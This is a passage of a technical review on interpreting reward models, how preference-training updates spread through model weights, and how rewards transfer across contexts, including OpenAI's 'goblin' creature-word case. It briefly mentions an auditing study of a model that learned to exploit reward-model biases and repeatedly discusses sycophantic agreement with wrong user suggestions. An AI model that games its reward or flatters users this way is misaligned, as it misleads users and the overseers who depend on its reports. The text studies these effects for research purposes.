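Researchers also need to know which property to edit. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose candidates. The model is given two responses, told which scored higher, and asked to describe specific behaviours that might explain the gap. Each behaviour is then added to the lower-scoring response and removed from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The results are used as preference data to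 train the explainer further.

Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. For an older method that works from a fixed list of attributes, 19% to 23% passed. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of proposals would pass by chance. So a fluent explanation of a reward will probably fail at least one test, even when it comes from a model trained for the task.

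### Searching for extreme responses

Some biases are too specific for anyone to guess. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing exercise on a model that had learned to exploit reward-model biases. *Diff Mining* (2026) reproduces the list of these biases, which includes higher scores for colour words, but only in Spanish. Searching for the highest-scoring responses does not require guessing the bias first.

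Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched every possible answer by limiting answers to one token. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Two reward models from the same developer ranked the tokens quite differently. The Gemma-based one ranked "LOVE" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest, while the Llama-based one ranked "freedom" highest and mostly fragments of computer code lowest.

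Both models also gave very low scores to some names for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that these words appear disproportionately in rejected responses because annotators were rejecting abuse. If so, this is another case where the labels didn't separate two properties, here naming a group and abusing it.

The team also compared the scores with rankings from a website where 12,515 people had judged pairs of concepts. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between people and reward models, compared with 0.55 between reward models. People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the reward models was 320th. The site's users aren't a representative sample and could see pictures, so the gap doesn't show that the reward models fail to reflect their annotators' preferences. The disagreement between reward models is stronger evidence that two high-ranking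 reward models can't be assumed to reward the same things.

Testing every longer response is impossible, so Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. On the Gemma-based model, the best single token scored 4.6, while a three-token search found `**LIFE.`, which scored 9.4. Many of the longer results were ungrammatical strings with emojis. Their scores are real properties of the reward model, but a policy that starts out writing ordinary English might never produce such strings, and a KL penalty would discourage it from moving towards them.

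### Features and directions inside the reward model

Researchers may be able to learn what a reward model's score depends on from its activations, without searching through texts. *SAFER* (2025) applies an SAE to a reward model's activations on safety-related preference pairs, picks out the features that seem relevant to safety, and tests these features by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data. *SteerRM* (2026) starts from pairs of responses that differ in format, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them while the reward model scores new text. Like steering, this tests for a causal effect, in this case on the score.

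Fein and colleagues used a simpler method. They averaged the final activations $h$ on hedged answers and on direct ones, took the difference, scaled it to length one to get a direction $p$, and removed that direction before the score was computed:

$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The intervention reduced the biases for length and hedging while lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to no less than 69.3%. However, it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or making something else worse. The reward model may therefore have no separate direction for flattery that a researcher could find and remove.

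Some researchers instead build reward models that are easier to read. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) places an SAE inside the reward model so that each score can be traced to a few features. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from a rubric of named behaviours and fits a weight to each. When Gemma labelled pairs using Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The weight was near zero for Qwen's labels and negative for those from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

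A developer can see a weight on sycophancy and change it, but its cause is less obvious. If the sycophantic answers were also better in some way that the rubric doesn't measure, the weight could reflect that advantage.

### Attribution along the reward head

In an ordinary reward model, the score comes from a single multiplication at the end of the network. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library and accompanying paper from April, uses this to split the score into parts. The final activations $h_{\text{final}}$ are a running total to which each layer has made two additions, one from its attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and one from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The reward head multiplies the total by a weight vector $w_r$ and adds a constant $b_r$, so

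$$r = w_r^{\top}h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\big(w_r^{\top}\text{attn}^{(\ell)} + w_r^{\top}\text{mlp}^{(\ell)}\big) + b_r$$

where $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the initial representation of the text and $\ell$ runs over the layers. Each term is the amount that one sublayer contributes to the score. Stopping the sum at an earlier layer also gives a provisional score, which shows how far through the network the preferred response takes the lead.

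Nadaf applied this to two reward models with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, using about 695 preference pairs for each. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 outputs one score. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 combines scores for 19 objectives, with weights that depend on the prompt. In Skywork, the gap between the two responses' scores reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM this happened earlier, at 64% to 78% on average, and varied much more from pair to pair. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors to the gap for at least 96% of pairs. By this measure, most of the gap seems to come from the last few layers.

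Nadaf checked this with activation patching. He ran the network on the preferred response, replaced one sublayer's activations with those from the other response, and measured how much the score changed. Sublayers with large contributions were not reliably important causes of the score. Across the 64 sublayers, the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, and no individual correlation was above 0.125. On one Skywork pair about helpfulness, the last MLP made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.3 points.

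The importance of the early layers isn't surprising, since every later layer works on their output. Nadaf attributes the weak effect of the late layers to redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network compensate for the change. That can't be the whole explanation for the last MLP, because only a normalisation step and the reward head come after it. Perhaps this MLP contributes a similar amount to both responses, so swapping its activations makes little difference.

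The comparison also uses only three pairs per reward model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, because patching takes about half an hour per pair. The correlations could easily change with more pairs. Still, none of the six results is a strong positive correlation, which is a good reason not to treat a contribution as a cause.

The same caution applies to named directions. Nadaf added directions for six concepts to Skywork's activations, and all six raised the score, including confidence (by 0.77 points per unit) and hedging (by 0.71). Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so the directions probably contain something besides the named concepts. The library's ready-made bias tests are weaker evidence still, because they have only one to three pairs for each bias. Skywork strongly penalises sycophancy in these tests, but Fein and colleagues' much larger test found substantial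 agreement with wrong suggestions in newer Skywork models. Nadaf also proposes splitting the reward into SAE features along $w_r$, but hasn't yet run that experiment.

### Explaining a score by preference examples

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains a high reward by pointing to preference pairs that may have produced it, rather than by naming a property. It treats the reward model's final activations as a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and the reward as a weighted sum of them. Each training pair is represented by the difference between the features of its chosen and rejected responses, $\phi(x,y_c) - \phi(x,y_r)$. Training raises the weighted sum for these differences, so a new response whose features resemble some of them should also score highly.

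The algorithm ranks the training pairs by distance from the response being explained. It adds the nearest pairs to a set until some weighted average of their features exactly matches the response's features. If no weighted average over the whole dataset would match, it uses the closest one as the target instead. The selected pairs and their weights are the explanation.

Liu and colleagues compare the features of one response with differences between the features of two, and the labels don't justify that step. Adding the same constant to every $\phi(x,y)$ would leave each difference and the best policy unchanged, but the response would then be near different training pairs and get a different explanation. They also assume that a response the policy writes must have a high reward, when it may simply have been common in the starting model.

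They tested the explanations indirectly. After training policies with 1.3 to 7 billion weights, they collected unsatisfactory responses and identified the training pairs that supposedly explained them. They reversed the reward model's training on those pairs, then trained the policy further using the new scores. On the prompts that had produced the unsatisfactory responses, the new policy's answers beat the old ones in 69% to 81% of comparisons, as judged by GPT-4 or another reward model. The method may therefore be useful for correcting bad responses. But the policy also received extra training on exactly those prompts, so we can't tell from the win rates alone whether the selected pairs caused the bad responses. A fairer test would also reverse the training on randomly chosen pairs and compare the results.

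### What a perfect reading would leave out

Researchers could understand a reward model completely and still not know which behaviour a policy would learn from it. Suppose the reward model rewards agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong, which gives no reason to expect flattery. If users in the training prompts were nearly always right, a policy that agreed with everyone would earn almost the same reward as one that first checked whether the user was right, so the policy could learn either rule.

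Researchers can also make the opposite error and expect a reward model's bias to affect training when no rollout triggers it. The high scores that Christian and colleagues found for strange strings are an example of such a bias. To predict what training will reinforce, researchers need to know the reward model's biases, what the policy writes during training, and how it generalises from the responses that score well.

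Studies of reward models have largely not tested this last step. Fein and colleagues didn't examine how the biases they measured pass into a trained policy. Nadaf leaves open whether removing a concept from the reward head would also remove it from a policy trained on the new scores. A developer who saved every rollout with its score could see which responses earned a reward. But if two rules would have produced the same rollouts, the developer couldn't tell from those records which one the policy learned.

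## How the updates are spread across the network

A developer may not be able to tell from rollout records which of two rules a policy learned, but also has the policy's weights from before and after preference training. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives the complete update. For a model with 8 billion weights, the update is a list of 8 billion mostly tiny numbers, and researchers have looked for patterns in such lists.

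An update can be spread out or concentrated in four senses. It can change many weights or few, and it can affect all layers or only some. Within a layer's weight matrix, it can have high or low rank, where rank is the number of independent directions in which the update can change the matrix's output. Its effect on behaviour can also depend on many parts of the network's computation or only a handful. Some results that seem to conflict are about different senses.

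### Changed weights in almost every matrix

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten public models before and after training. The comparison covered seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO, DPO and some methods related to DPO. The researchers treated a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001.

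By this count, preference training and reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights. DPO changed 18.6% of the weights in the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 and 4.8% in the 70-billion-weight version. More than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning changed 14.0% of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. SFT changed far more, between 85% and 94%.

The changed weights were spread across the layers. In a DPO model and one trained with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, a similar share of weights changed in nearly every matrix. The layer normalisation weights, which rescale activations, were the exception and hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) instead reports that most updates from reinforcement learning are in the intermediate layers.

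Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had nearly full rank. In four models, the average rank of the update matrices was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. It may seem odd that an update can leave most weights alone and still have full rank, but a small example shows how:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&2&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\2&2&2&2\\1&1&1&1\\3&3&3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

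If a layer receives activations $x$, the update $A$ changes its output by $Ax$. Update $A$ changes only 4 of the 16 weights, but with a suitable $x$ it can move the output in any direction, so its rank is 4. Update $B$ changes all 16 weights, but $Bx$ is always a multiple of (1, 2, 1, 3), so its rank is 1. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, changing a fifth of the weights means about 800 changes per row, which is more than enough for full rank.

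Rank also counts weak directions the same as strong ones. If the diagonal of $A$ were 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the rank of $A$ would still be 4, although the first direction would account for 99.97% of the update's squared size.

Even when an update is full-rank, a lower-rank one might have been enough. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank addition to them. The report found that even rank-1 additions could match full training in reinforcement learning.

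### Training the changed weights alone

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether updating only the changed weights was enough. They trained a model in the ordinary way and recorded which weights changed. They then returned to the starting model and repeated the training with the same data and settings, but blocked all updates to the other weights.

The second model matched the first at 94.0% of its weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME. It also scored slightly higher on tests, averaging 41.9 rather than 40.3 on five reasoning and knowledge tests with DPO, and 72.2 rather than 69.8 on mathematics with PRIME. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that training the subnetwork alone produces nearly the same model.

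The frozen weights had barely moved in the first run, which makes the result less surprising. It shows that their small movements were unnecessary for these scores, but training a different set of weights might have worked as well. A comparison with a random set of the same size could have tested this. The tests covered reasoning and knowledge, so they could have missed a difference in tone or flattery.

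Mukherjee and colleagues add that all weights in the two models agreed to within 0.0001. That is a loose standard here, because the peak learning rate for DPO was 0.0000005. A weight moving by that amount at each step would need 200 steps in the same direction to change by 0.0001.

The share of weights that change also depends less on the algorithm than the contrast with SFT suggests. SFT left 91.2% of the weights unchanged when it trained a model on its own correct answers, while DPO left only about 7% unchanged when it used responses unlike those the model would write. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from a GRPO run made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged, against 69.8% with them). Mukherjee and colleagues therefore attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability.

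### What rounding hides

Part of the sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. These models use bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant binary digits. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, apart. The stored value changes only once the exact value is more than half that distance away from it.

Most training uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each gradient so that a weight typically moves by about the learning rate at each step, even if its gradient is small. If each step is 0.000001, the number of steps in one direction needed to change the stored weight is

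$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2^{-13}}{10^{-6}} \approx 61$$

At the peak learning rate that Mukherjee and colleagues used for DPO, it would take about 122 steps. A single step at that rate is enough to change a weight of 0.0002, because the neighbouring values are less than 0.000001 apart.

Small steps can add up only if the training software stores them. Standard software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it to bfloat16 whenever the network processes text. A weight can therefore change for dozens of steps in the 32-bit copy before the change affects the network's output.

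Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights as they learned mathematics through GRPO. At each step about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, so training was acting on almost the whole network, but about 99% of the stored values stayed the same because rounding hid most of the changes.

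Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, provide the most direct test. When they repeated their training with 32-bit weights, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. The update matrices had full rank under every algorithm they tried, including SFT, so full rank doesn't distinguish reinforcement learning either. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate.

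The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the threshold used. With a fixed threshold of 0.00001, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, although bfloat16 can represent the difference. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their count with smaller thresholds, the share of unchanged weights fell sharply for some models.

| Model | Method | Unchanged to within 0.00001 | Unchanged to within 0.00000001 |
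|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

In this recount, 12% to 50% of weights counted as changed at the strictest threshold, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues used a test that adjusts to the size of each weight, mostly on newer models trained to reason. They found that reinforcement learning changed 8% to 64% of weights, while SFT changed 81.2% to 99.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore changes fewer weights than SFT, but often too many to call a small subnetwork.

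Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. The 32-bit copy accumulates small steps, so a weight that looks unchanged after thousands of them must have received updates that were very weak or largely cancelled out. They argue that the structure of the pretrained network determines which weights get consistent updates, and that it steers updates away from the weights that matter most to each matrix's strongest directions.

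They found, as predicted, that fewer of those important weights changed than expected by chance, and more of the small ones did. But rounding alone would also favour small weights. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate from the sizes of the weights that 95% to 98% should look unchanged after one step, which is most of the effect they measured. Rounding explains much less about a whole run, where the direction of the updates matters more. The two explanations are compatible, and it is still unclear how much each contributes.

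### Effects that seem to come from one layer

Other researchers start from behaviour and look for the part of the network that produces it. Chaudhury did this by patching activations between two versions of one model. Nadaf used a similar method on reward models, but Chaudhury's replacement activations come from a different network processing the same text.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B with its Instruct version, using 80 preference pairs from an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair he measured how strongly a model favoured the chosen response $y_c$ over the rejected one $y_r$:

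$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x)$$

He then replaced the activations of one layer in the pretrained model with those from the Instruct model and measured $\Delta \log p$ again. Patching the middle layers raised it most, while patching early and late layers had little effect. Patching in random noise also had almost no effect.

Chaudhury also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to see which layers' activation changes predicted the gain. Of the 16 layers, it kept only layer 8. In a further test at layer 9, he patched in only the four strongest directions of the Instruct model's activations. The average gain was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full patch. He concludes that alignment, at least in this model, is concentrated in a few directions in the middle of the network.

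The evidence for a single layer is weak. Activation changes in neighbouring layers tend to be highly correlated, and LASSO often keeps one of several correlated predictors and drops the others. The coefficient for layer 8 was also negative (−0.18), so larger changes there went with smaller gains. The test with four directions is also weak evidence, because Chaudhury extracted the directions from the Instruct model's activations rather than from the difference between the two models. They may therefore largely represent what the models have in common.

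The patching results are also hard to reconcile with each other. If a patch replaces a layer's whole output, a patch at the last layer gives the pretrained model nearly everything the Instruct model has computed. It should reproduce the Instruct model's preferences better than any earlier patch, but Chaudhury found that patching the last layer had little effect. The large gain from patching the middle layers may therefore come partly from combining two mismatched networks. Putting the pretrained model's activations into the Instruct model changed little, so the Instruct model doesn't seem to depend on any single layer.

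Finally, the comparison doesn't isolate preference training, because the two versions differ by all the training after pretraining. Chaudhury calls the Instruct model preference-tuned but also describes it as the product of supervised fine-tuning.

### How DPO reduces toxicity

Research on toxic language gives a better example of an effect that first looked local. It concerns the neurons in each layer's MLP. Neuron $i$ has an activation $m_i$, which depends on the text, and a fixed output vector $v_i$. The MLP's output is the sum of all its neurons' contributions:

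$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by lowering the activations of a few toxic neurons, whose output vectors promote swear words and slurs. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They trained each model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text and measured its toxicity on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme responses.

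To find the toxic neurons, Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, which gave them a toxicity direction in each model. They picked the 256 neurons whose output vectors were closest to that direction. In the original model, they set these neurons' activations to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If Lee and colleagues were right, this should have reproduced most of the improvement.

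It reproduced 24% of the toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium, the model that Lee and colleagues had studied, 16.5% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. DPO had changed activations slightly throughout the network. Just over half of the neurons came to contribute less to the toxicity direction and the rest more, so the overall reduction was the difference between two large opposing totals.

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether their output vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity about 85% as much as DPO did in Llama, and more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. The patch could outdo DPO because it left out the neurons that DPO had pushed towards toxicity. The four groups together contain about 240,000 neurons in Llama, more than half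 of the total, so the result isn't evidence for four special components.

A second experiment used no information from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, each in the direction that reduced its contribution to toxicity.

| Toxicity score | Original | After DPO | 256 neurons patched | 55% of neurons changed by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.203 |
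| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.125 |

The tiny changes reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though they made the models somewhat worse at continuing ordinary Wikipedia text. So a large reduction in toxicity doesn't require a large change to any neuron. Together with the measured activation changes, this result makes it unlikely that a small set of toxic neurons explains DPO's effect, though it doesn't prove that DPO works in the same way as the tiny changes.

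### Many weights acting through few directions

The toxicity result shows how a change can be spread over the network and still be simple to describe. Let $\Delta W$ be the update to a weight matrix and $p$ a direction in the layer's output, such as the one for toxicity. The update shifts the output along $p$ by

$$p^{\top}\Delta W\,x = \sum_{i,j} p_i\,\Delta W_{ij}\,x_j$$

Every changed weight adds a small term to this sum. For example, an output might depend on 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and each weight might change by 0.00012, the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02. If every change has the same sign as its input, the output shifts by about 0.5. If the signs are random, the typical shift is only about 0.008. The number and size of the changes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how their signs match those of the inputs.

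In the first case, each weight supplies only 1/4,096 of the effect, so a researcher who looked for the largest changes would find nothing. Measuring activations along the right direction would show a clear shift.

A full-rank update can also have a low-rank effect on a particular set of texts. Suppose that in all of those texts the activations entering the layer are multiples of (1, 1, 0, 0). The matrix $A$ from the earlier example then changes the output only along (1, 2, 0, 0), although its rank is 4. Its other directions matter only for texts with different activations. Even if Chaudhury's result holds up, it wouldn't contradict the ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues report, because his four directions come from 80 preference pairs and their ranks cover every possible input.

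However, some behaviours may not be concentrated in a few directions. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the toxicity direction from the last layer's activations in Llama, toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.335, but DPO lowered it much further, to 0.241. In GPT-2, they also found signs that toxicity has several directions, each linked to different offensive words.

### Why a list of changed weights names no behaviour

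Training tends to change the same parts of the network whatever behaviour it reinforces, so a developer can't identify the reinforced behaviours just by looking up which weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues compared a DPO model with a PRIME model trained from the same starting point on different data. Of the weights that changed in the DPO model, 59.1% also changed in the PRIME model, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared 60.5% of their changed weights, compared with 36.7% expected by chance.

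Zhu and colleagues found similar overlap across five reinforcement learning runs that used different data and algorithms. The positions of the changes therefore depend considerably on the starting model. Their directions may depend more on what each run taught, since *Sparsity Curse* reports that two models' updates at the same layer are nearly orthogonal, meaning they point in unrelated directions. But random noise would also produce unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions.

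Another of Zhu and colleagues' experiments shows how little the positions mean by themselves. An attention sublayer multiplies its input by a value matrix $W_v$ and later by an output matrix $W_o$. If both are multiplied by the same rotation $R$, the rotations cancel:

$$(W_v R)(W_o R)^{\top} = W_v R R^{\top} W_o^{\top} = W_v W_o^{\top}$$

The rotation changes the individual weights but not the network's behaviour. When Zhu and colleagues trained the altered model, the positions of the weights that changed in the rotated layer overlapped with those from an unaltered run only at the level of chance. In the layers they hadn't rotated, the overlap stayed high. They take this as evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates. It also means that two networks with identical behaviour can go through the same training and end up with different lists of changed weights.

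Individual weights and neurons also serve more than one function. Yang and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 whose output pointed towards one direction of toxicity and away from another. A change to such a neuron could make one kind of offensive language rarer and another more common. It might also affect behaviours unrelated to toxicity that nobody measured.

The final update also combines the contributions of all the training examples. In reinforcement learning, it is roughly the sum of the pushes from every rollout. If playful answers push a weight up by 0.0009 in total and careful factual answers push it down by 0.0003, the developer sees only an increase of 0.0006, which many other combinations could have produced. If the two pushes had been equal, the developer would have seen no change. In the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues analysed, about 8% of the weights received updates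 that cancelled out.

Patching doesn't solve this problem, because a patch can work at a layer that training didn't change. Suppose training alters layer 3 so that it marks a user's claim as doubtful. Layers 4 to 12 pass this information along, and layer 13 uses it to write a correction, which it could already do before training. Patching the new model's layer 8 activations into the old model would transfer the new behaviour even if no weight in layer 8 had changed. Lee and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the lower activations of the toxic neurons, which they attributed to weight changes in earlier layers. Yang and colleagues found that the neurons' own output vectors hardly changed.

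The size of an update, like its location, is a poor guide to behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network on a new task and measured how much it forgot of an old one. The total size of the weight changes explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, and the best of their weight-based measures explained 58%. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks' outputs on the new task explained 96%. The experiment used a toy network and measured only one kind of side effect.

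Finding the layer that controls a preference does not explain what the preference is for. Even if Chaudhury had proved that layer 8 controls the preference for chosen responses, the layer might be responding to politeness, caution or anything else that distinguishes those responses from the rejected ones. To find out which, researchers would need texts that vary these qualities separately, as they do with reward models. Yang and colleagues could say more about what had changed because they chose toxicity in advance and had labelled examples of it. Researchers have no labelled examples of a behaviour that nobody suspects, so they cannot train a probe for it.

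## How a reward in one context changes behaviour in others

The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a reward applied only to playful answers, or only to programming tasks, can change what the model writes in other contexts.

### How an update reaches other prompts

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe this spread with a formula from earlier work. If training takes very small steps and has no KL penalty, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes at the rate

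$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[A(x',y')\,K_\theta\big]$$

where $t$ is training time and $x'$ runs over all $N$ training prompts. The average is over the policy's responses $y'$ to $x'$, and $A(x',y')$ is the reward of $y'$ minus the average reward for $x'$. The term $K_\theta$ measures how similar two updates are:

$$K_\theta = g(x,y)\cdot g(x',y'), \qquad \text{where } g(x,y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

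$K_\theta$ is positive if a step that makes $y'$ more probable after $x'$ also makes $y$ more probable after $x$. The formula is the covariance rule with $K_\theta$ in place of the property $f$. A response to one prompt becomes more probable if responses with similar gradients tend to score above average on other prompts. If every prompt had its own weights, $K_\theta$ would be zero between different prompts, and a reward on one prompt would not change behaviour on another.

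Li, Pandey and Chen tested how rewarding an answer to one problem affects answers to others, using a small network with about 100,000 weights that learned 64 multiplication problems. The grader accepted the correct answer to each problem and also one wrong answer. When each problem had a different wrong answer, training cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, that share ended at 16%. A control policy with separate weights for each problem showed almost no such difference.

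The shared weights explain both results. Rejecting a particular wrong answer on any one problem makes it less likely on the others too, and accepting it makes it more likely. The size of the effect is less certain. One of the ten runs behind the 16% figure ended at 56%, and the median was 11%, slightly below the starting share. With a larger learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average.

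As a second example of how far a habit might spread, suppose that the log-odds of a creature word, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are the sum of a shared weight and a weight specific to the personality the user has chosen. Training under a playful personality raises the rate there from 2% to 6%, increasing the log-odds by 1.14. If the whole increase is in the shared weight, the rate in ordinary answers rises from 0.1% to 0.31%, so it roughly triples in both settings. If the two weights change equally, the log-odds in ordinary answers rise by half as much, and the rate reaches only 0.18%. A penalty on creature words in ordinary answers would push the shared weight back down, but a reward unaffected by those words would not.

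Developers often want a reward in one context to improve behaviour in others. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with an automatic checker. But training with a checker left the quality of chat answers low, whatever the prompts were. So sharing weights makes transfer possible, but what transfers also depends on what the reward measures.

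### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

The creature words come from a case that OpenAI investigated over several months. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggests the new model was responsible, but a new model differs from the old one in many ways, so the rise alone is weak evidence of which part of training caused it.

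The company saw a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 and looked at which conversations contained the words. ChatGPT had a personality setting called Nerdy, which used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to make the model act as a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

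OpenAI argues that a general fashion for the word "goblin" would have spread more evenly. But its concentration in the nerdy assistant's responses doesn't show that a reward was responsible. The system prompt alone encourages the sort of language in which goblins turn up, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI also compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This is better evidence about the reward than the previous comparison, because differences in how easy the tasks are to score well on don't distort it. By the covariance rule, a higher average score is enough to reinforce the words under the Nerdy prompt.

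OpenAI concludes that it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures. That may be right, but the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the earlier calculation showed that a reward for playfulness alone can double the rate of creature words. Replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and rescoring the answer would help separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

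The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so none of this explains the goblins in ordinary answers. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without that prompt. As mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The example above produces the same pattern when the whole change is in the shared weight. Of the evidence in this case, this is the strongest for transfer between contexts.

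This still compares two trends within the same training. If another reward favoured creature words in all answers, both rates would rise together without any transfer. OpenAI's audit makes this less likely, because the Nerdy reward stood out from the other signals. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would be a much stronger test, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

### Feedback through reused outputs

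A habit can also spread through training data, because developers often use a model's own answers as examples for later SFT or as responses in preference pairs. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarding a playful style makes creature words more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts become SFT examples, and training on them makes the model even more likely to use those words. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

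Continuing the example, suppose a tenth of the answers in the SFT data are playful and the rest are ordinary. Creatures appear in 6% of the playful answers and 0.31% of the ordinary ones, for an average of 0.88%. If the developer removes the personality instructions before reusing the answers, a model that imitates the data closely will mention creatures in about 0.88% of ordinary answers, nearly three times as often as before, even though no reward is applied at this stage. If the instructions stay attached, the model can learn that creatures belong with the playful personality, and the rate in ordinary answers might not rise as much. Selecting the highest-scoring answers for reuse may make the habit more common, because those answers contain more creature words.

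The later history of the goblin mentions fits both routes. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company attributes the fall to the retirement, which took the Nerdy prompt out of use, so we can't learn from it how the habit got into the weights. GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even compared with GPT-5.4's answers without the Nerdy prompt.

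The creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data could explain that rise. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected it directly. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have needed training runs with the reward alone, the reused answers alone, both, and neither. Instead, it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which was a sensible fix but changed both at once.

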